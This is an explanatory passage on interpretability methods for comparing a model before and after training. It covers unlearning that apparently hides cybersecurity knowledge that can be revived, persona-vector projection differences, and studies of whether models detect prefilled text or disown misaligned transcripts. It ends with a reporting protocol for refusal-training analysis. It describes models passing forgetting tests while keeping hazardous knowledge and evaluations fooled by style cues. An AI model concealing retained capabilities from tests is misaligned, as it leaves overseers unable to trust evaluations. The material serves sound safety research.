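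A model trained to forget dangerous knowledge can appear from its output to have changed more deeply than it has. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in models before and after such "unlearning" and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

A Chinese news report on this work, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), describes two ways of scoring the same multiple-choice cybersecurity questions. When the models had to choose A, B, C or D, some scored close to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probability each model gave to the text of each answer. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

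Here, the supplied text gave evidence of knowledge that did not show in the model's own choice of letter. Some correct answers may be more probable simply because of their wording, but an intervention supports the conclusion that the model kept the knowledge. According to the same report, unlearning had shifted the activations on these questions in a common direction. For two of the methods, removing that direction raised the share of questions where the correct answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%.

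Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) reports a similar gap without examining the models' internal states. Standard tests suggested that a model had forgotten the information, but changing the questions and using strategic prompts suggested that it had not. Refusal training calls for the same caution, because if E refuses every request in a standard test, it may have lost the ability to describe embezzlement, or it may have learned to refuse requests phrased like those in the test.

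### Comparing training answers with the model's own

Researchers can also use a difference between texts to predict what training will do. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues looked for directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits such as flattery, malice and a tendency to make things up. For each trait, they had the model answer questions under instructions to show the trait and under instructions to avoid it. The trait's direction is the difference between the average activations over the two groups of answers.

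They then asked which training data would strengthen a trait. Let q_i be a prompt in the training data, y_i the response that goes with it, and y′_i the response that the model writes to the same prompt before training. Let a_B(q, y) be the average activation of the original model B over the response, and let v be the trait's direction, scaled to length 1. The projection difference is

ΔP = average over i of [a_B(q_i, y_i) − a_B(q_i, y′_i)] · v

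The second term is there because the training responses alone can be misleading. Suppose one dataset asks for speeches by film villains, and its responses score 3.0 along the direction for malice. If B's own speeches score 2.9, the dataset asks for little that B doesn't already do, and the difference is 0.1. A second dataset contains slightly spiteful answers to ordinary questions. They score only 1.0, but B's own answers score −0.5, so the difference is 1.5. The second dataset is much more likely to make the model malicious, although its responses look milder. (These figures are invented.)

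The projection difference compares two texts in one model, because E doesn't exist yet. In the crossed design it corresponds to the text effect, with the training responses in place of E's answers. It can help a developer decide which data to remove, but it can't show what training changed. To measure that change, Chen and colleagues compared the original and fine-tuned models at the last token of identical prompts, before either model generated a response.

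Off-policy artifacts can also affect the projection difference, because the training responses usually come from another writer, while the responses they are compared with are the model's own. If unfamiliar text shifts the model's activations partly along v, the score of every dataset by another writer will shift by a similar amount. This shift would largely cancel out when a developer compares datasets by the same writer. It would matter more when comparing human-written data with answers sampled from a related model.

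Measuring a trait in both models along one direction also assumes that the direction still represents the trait after training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) provides some evidence that it does. Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the fully trained chat model toward the trait, and the paper describes post-training as only adjusting the trait's "volume". But the developer still needs to check the direction in the edited model, as with a probe.

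### Models that notice a prefill

Some safety tests put a harmful or misaligned opening in the model's turn and check whether the model continues it. These tests are useful because a model may otherwise reach such situations too rarely to study. But the opening is off-policy, and the model may respond to that as well as to the content. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang et al.) measures how often this happens.

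The researchers started by writing 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They avoided harmful content because a model that refuses to continue a threat may simply object to threats. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only the questions that a model answered the same way every time. For Claude Opus 4.5, 652 questions remained.

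The researchers then inserted text that argued for one of the options. This text was the beginning of the model's reasoning, the first words of its answer, or a complete earlier turn in the conversation. For Claude and other closed models, the "reasoning" was a visible block at the start of the answer, which may not work the same way as their hidden reasoning.

The researchers measured *resistance*, where the model's final choice went against the inserted text. They also measured *detection*, where the model answered "not me" when asked afterwards whether someone had tampered with its earlier words. It had to answer immediately, without reasoning.

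When the inserted text argued against its usual preference, Claude Opus 4.5 detected it in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where the text was. It never gave a false alarm on text that it had really written. With inserted reasoning it returned to its usual preference 48.6% of the time. The two measures often disagreed:

| Inserted text | Detected, but followed anyway | Resisted, but not detected |
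|---|---|---|
| Start of the reasoning | 11% | 25% |
| Start of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Complete earlier turn | 4% | 28% |

Across all models, positions and directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08, so models or conditions with high detection rates don't tend to have high resistance rates. The two can still be related within one model. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted inserted reasoning in 48.6% of cases and didn't detect the insertion in half of those, so it both detected and resisted in about 24% of cases. It therefore resisted about two thirds of the insertions it detected, compared with just under 40% of the others. Detection may cause some of this resistance, or some questions may make both more likely.

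Detection and resistance seem to depend on different features of the text. When other models rephrased the inserted text but kept its arguments, the odds that Claude Opus 4.5 would detect it rose almost fivefold, while resistance changed little. Arguing against the model's preference instead of for it multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32 and those of detection by less than two. Gemini 3 Flash, however, responded to the direction of the argument and not to the style.

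Detection rates also depend on how the researchers ask. With the most helpful form of the question, Claude Opus 4.5 detected 95% of the inserted reasoning. Its 35% rate in the main test is therefore a lower bound on what it can detect, and when it answers "me", its activations may still contain information about the insertion. The study was purely behavioural, so it can't show where in the network that information might be.

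### Formatting, success and other clues

Wang and colleagues also tested longer transcripts, including some in which the supplied turns described seriously misaligned actions. Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of these. This figure is hard to interpret because the researchers had no transcripts in which Claude had taken such actions itself. A model that tends to disown misdeeds, including its own, could get the same result.

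A model can also answer that it didn't produce ordinary work that was its own. On transcripts of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful attempts. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to identify successful attempts as their own than failed ones, so their answers partly reflected the quality of the work. Claude Opus 4.5 identified its own programming transcripts well but was close to chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 showed the opposite pattern.

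Some clues came from the testing software. When one program reloaded saved conversations, it inserted tags into messages that GPT-5.2 had written. The tags were visible only in the raw data sent to the model. Claude Opus 4.5's output cited them as evidence that the messages weren't its own, and removing them changed the results considerably. An activation comparison on the same transcripts would also have included the effect of the tags, probably without anyone noticing.

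In a more controlled test, 14 models received the same conversations with some of the assistant's turns replaced. The best of them, Claude Opus 4.6, distinguished original turns from replacements with an AUROC of 0.80. But when the researchers simply asked the models to continue, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned a replacement.

If a model stops misconduct that was written for it, it may be well behaved, or it may have reacted to words that don't resemble its own. The test doesn't show what it would do after a misstep of its own. A model that doesn't mention the insertion may still have reacted to it, since Claude often went back to its own preference without reporting anything unusual. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately, and checking how realistic the supplied text is.

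The problem is worse when researchers compare a model before safety training (B) and after it (E). If the training also changed the model's style, a transcript in the old style is less familiar to E than to B, so E might abandon it more often even if training left E just as willing to misbehave. Harmless transcripts in the same style would help researchers detect this. If E also departs from those more often than B does, part of its apparent improvement probably comes from the mismatch in style.

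### A reporting protocol

A developer studying how refusal training affected a model's processing of requests about embezzlement can guard against most of these errors by reporting a few more things.

The developer should report which person or model wrote each text, under which system prompt and sampling settings, and whether anyone selected or edited it. "We compared the models on harmful answers" could refer to B's advice or to a third model's answers, and the results might differ. The developer should also save the tokens and check that both models receive the same ones, including any formatting markers. If B was never trained on the chat template, running both models with and without it shows how much of the difference between them the template causes.

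The developer should then run both models on both texts and report all four results instead of a single difference. The results for the last token of the question should be listed separately. Ordinary requests, like the 300 prompts in the SafeSteer test, are a useful control for side effects, but they can't replace harmful requests.

The next step is to match the texts on surprise, because models process predictable text differently. E's refusal will usually have higher surprise under B than under E. The developer can collect many refusals from other writers and keep those with about equal surprise under both models, or sample B repeatedly and keep its rare refusals. The opening words will be hard to match because training changed them most, so the developer should report surprise separately for the opening and the rest of the answer. Matching average surprise still leaves differences in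 style and length, which need their own checks.

Finally, the developer should test whether the difference matters when E writes. As with an edited fact, the developer can replace E's activation at the last token of the question with B's and count the refusals, using a random change of equal size as a control. With invented results, the report might contain a table like this:

| What to report | Result |
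|---|---|
| Sources | 200 answers each from B and E at temperature 1; 200 refusals from a third model |
| Format | Same chat template and system prompt; identical tokens for both models |
| Surprise after the first ten tokens, third model's refusals | B 0.9 nats per token, E 0.9 |
| Probe score on B's advice | B 0.20, E 0.25 |
| Probe score on E's refusals | B 0.50, E 0.80 |
| Probe score on the third model's refusals | B 0.52, E 0.80 |
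| E's refusals in free generation | 96% |
| The same, with B's activation at the last token of the question | 41% |
| The same, with a random change of equal size | 95% |

The difference is 0.28 on the third model's refusals and 0.30 on E's own, so authorship explains little of the result. If the probe still works in E, the training seems to have changed how E processes refusals, whoever wrote them. The drop from 96% to 41% shows that E's refusals depend partly on its state before it writes the first word. Neither result shows that the change extends beyond requests like these. To test that, the developer would have to repeat the free-generation test with other wordings, other financial crimes and longer conversations, and with a prefill that begins to give the advice.
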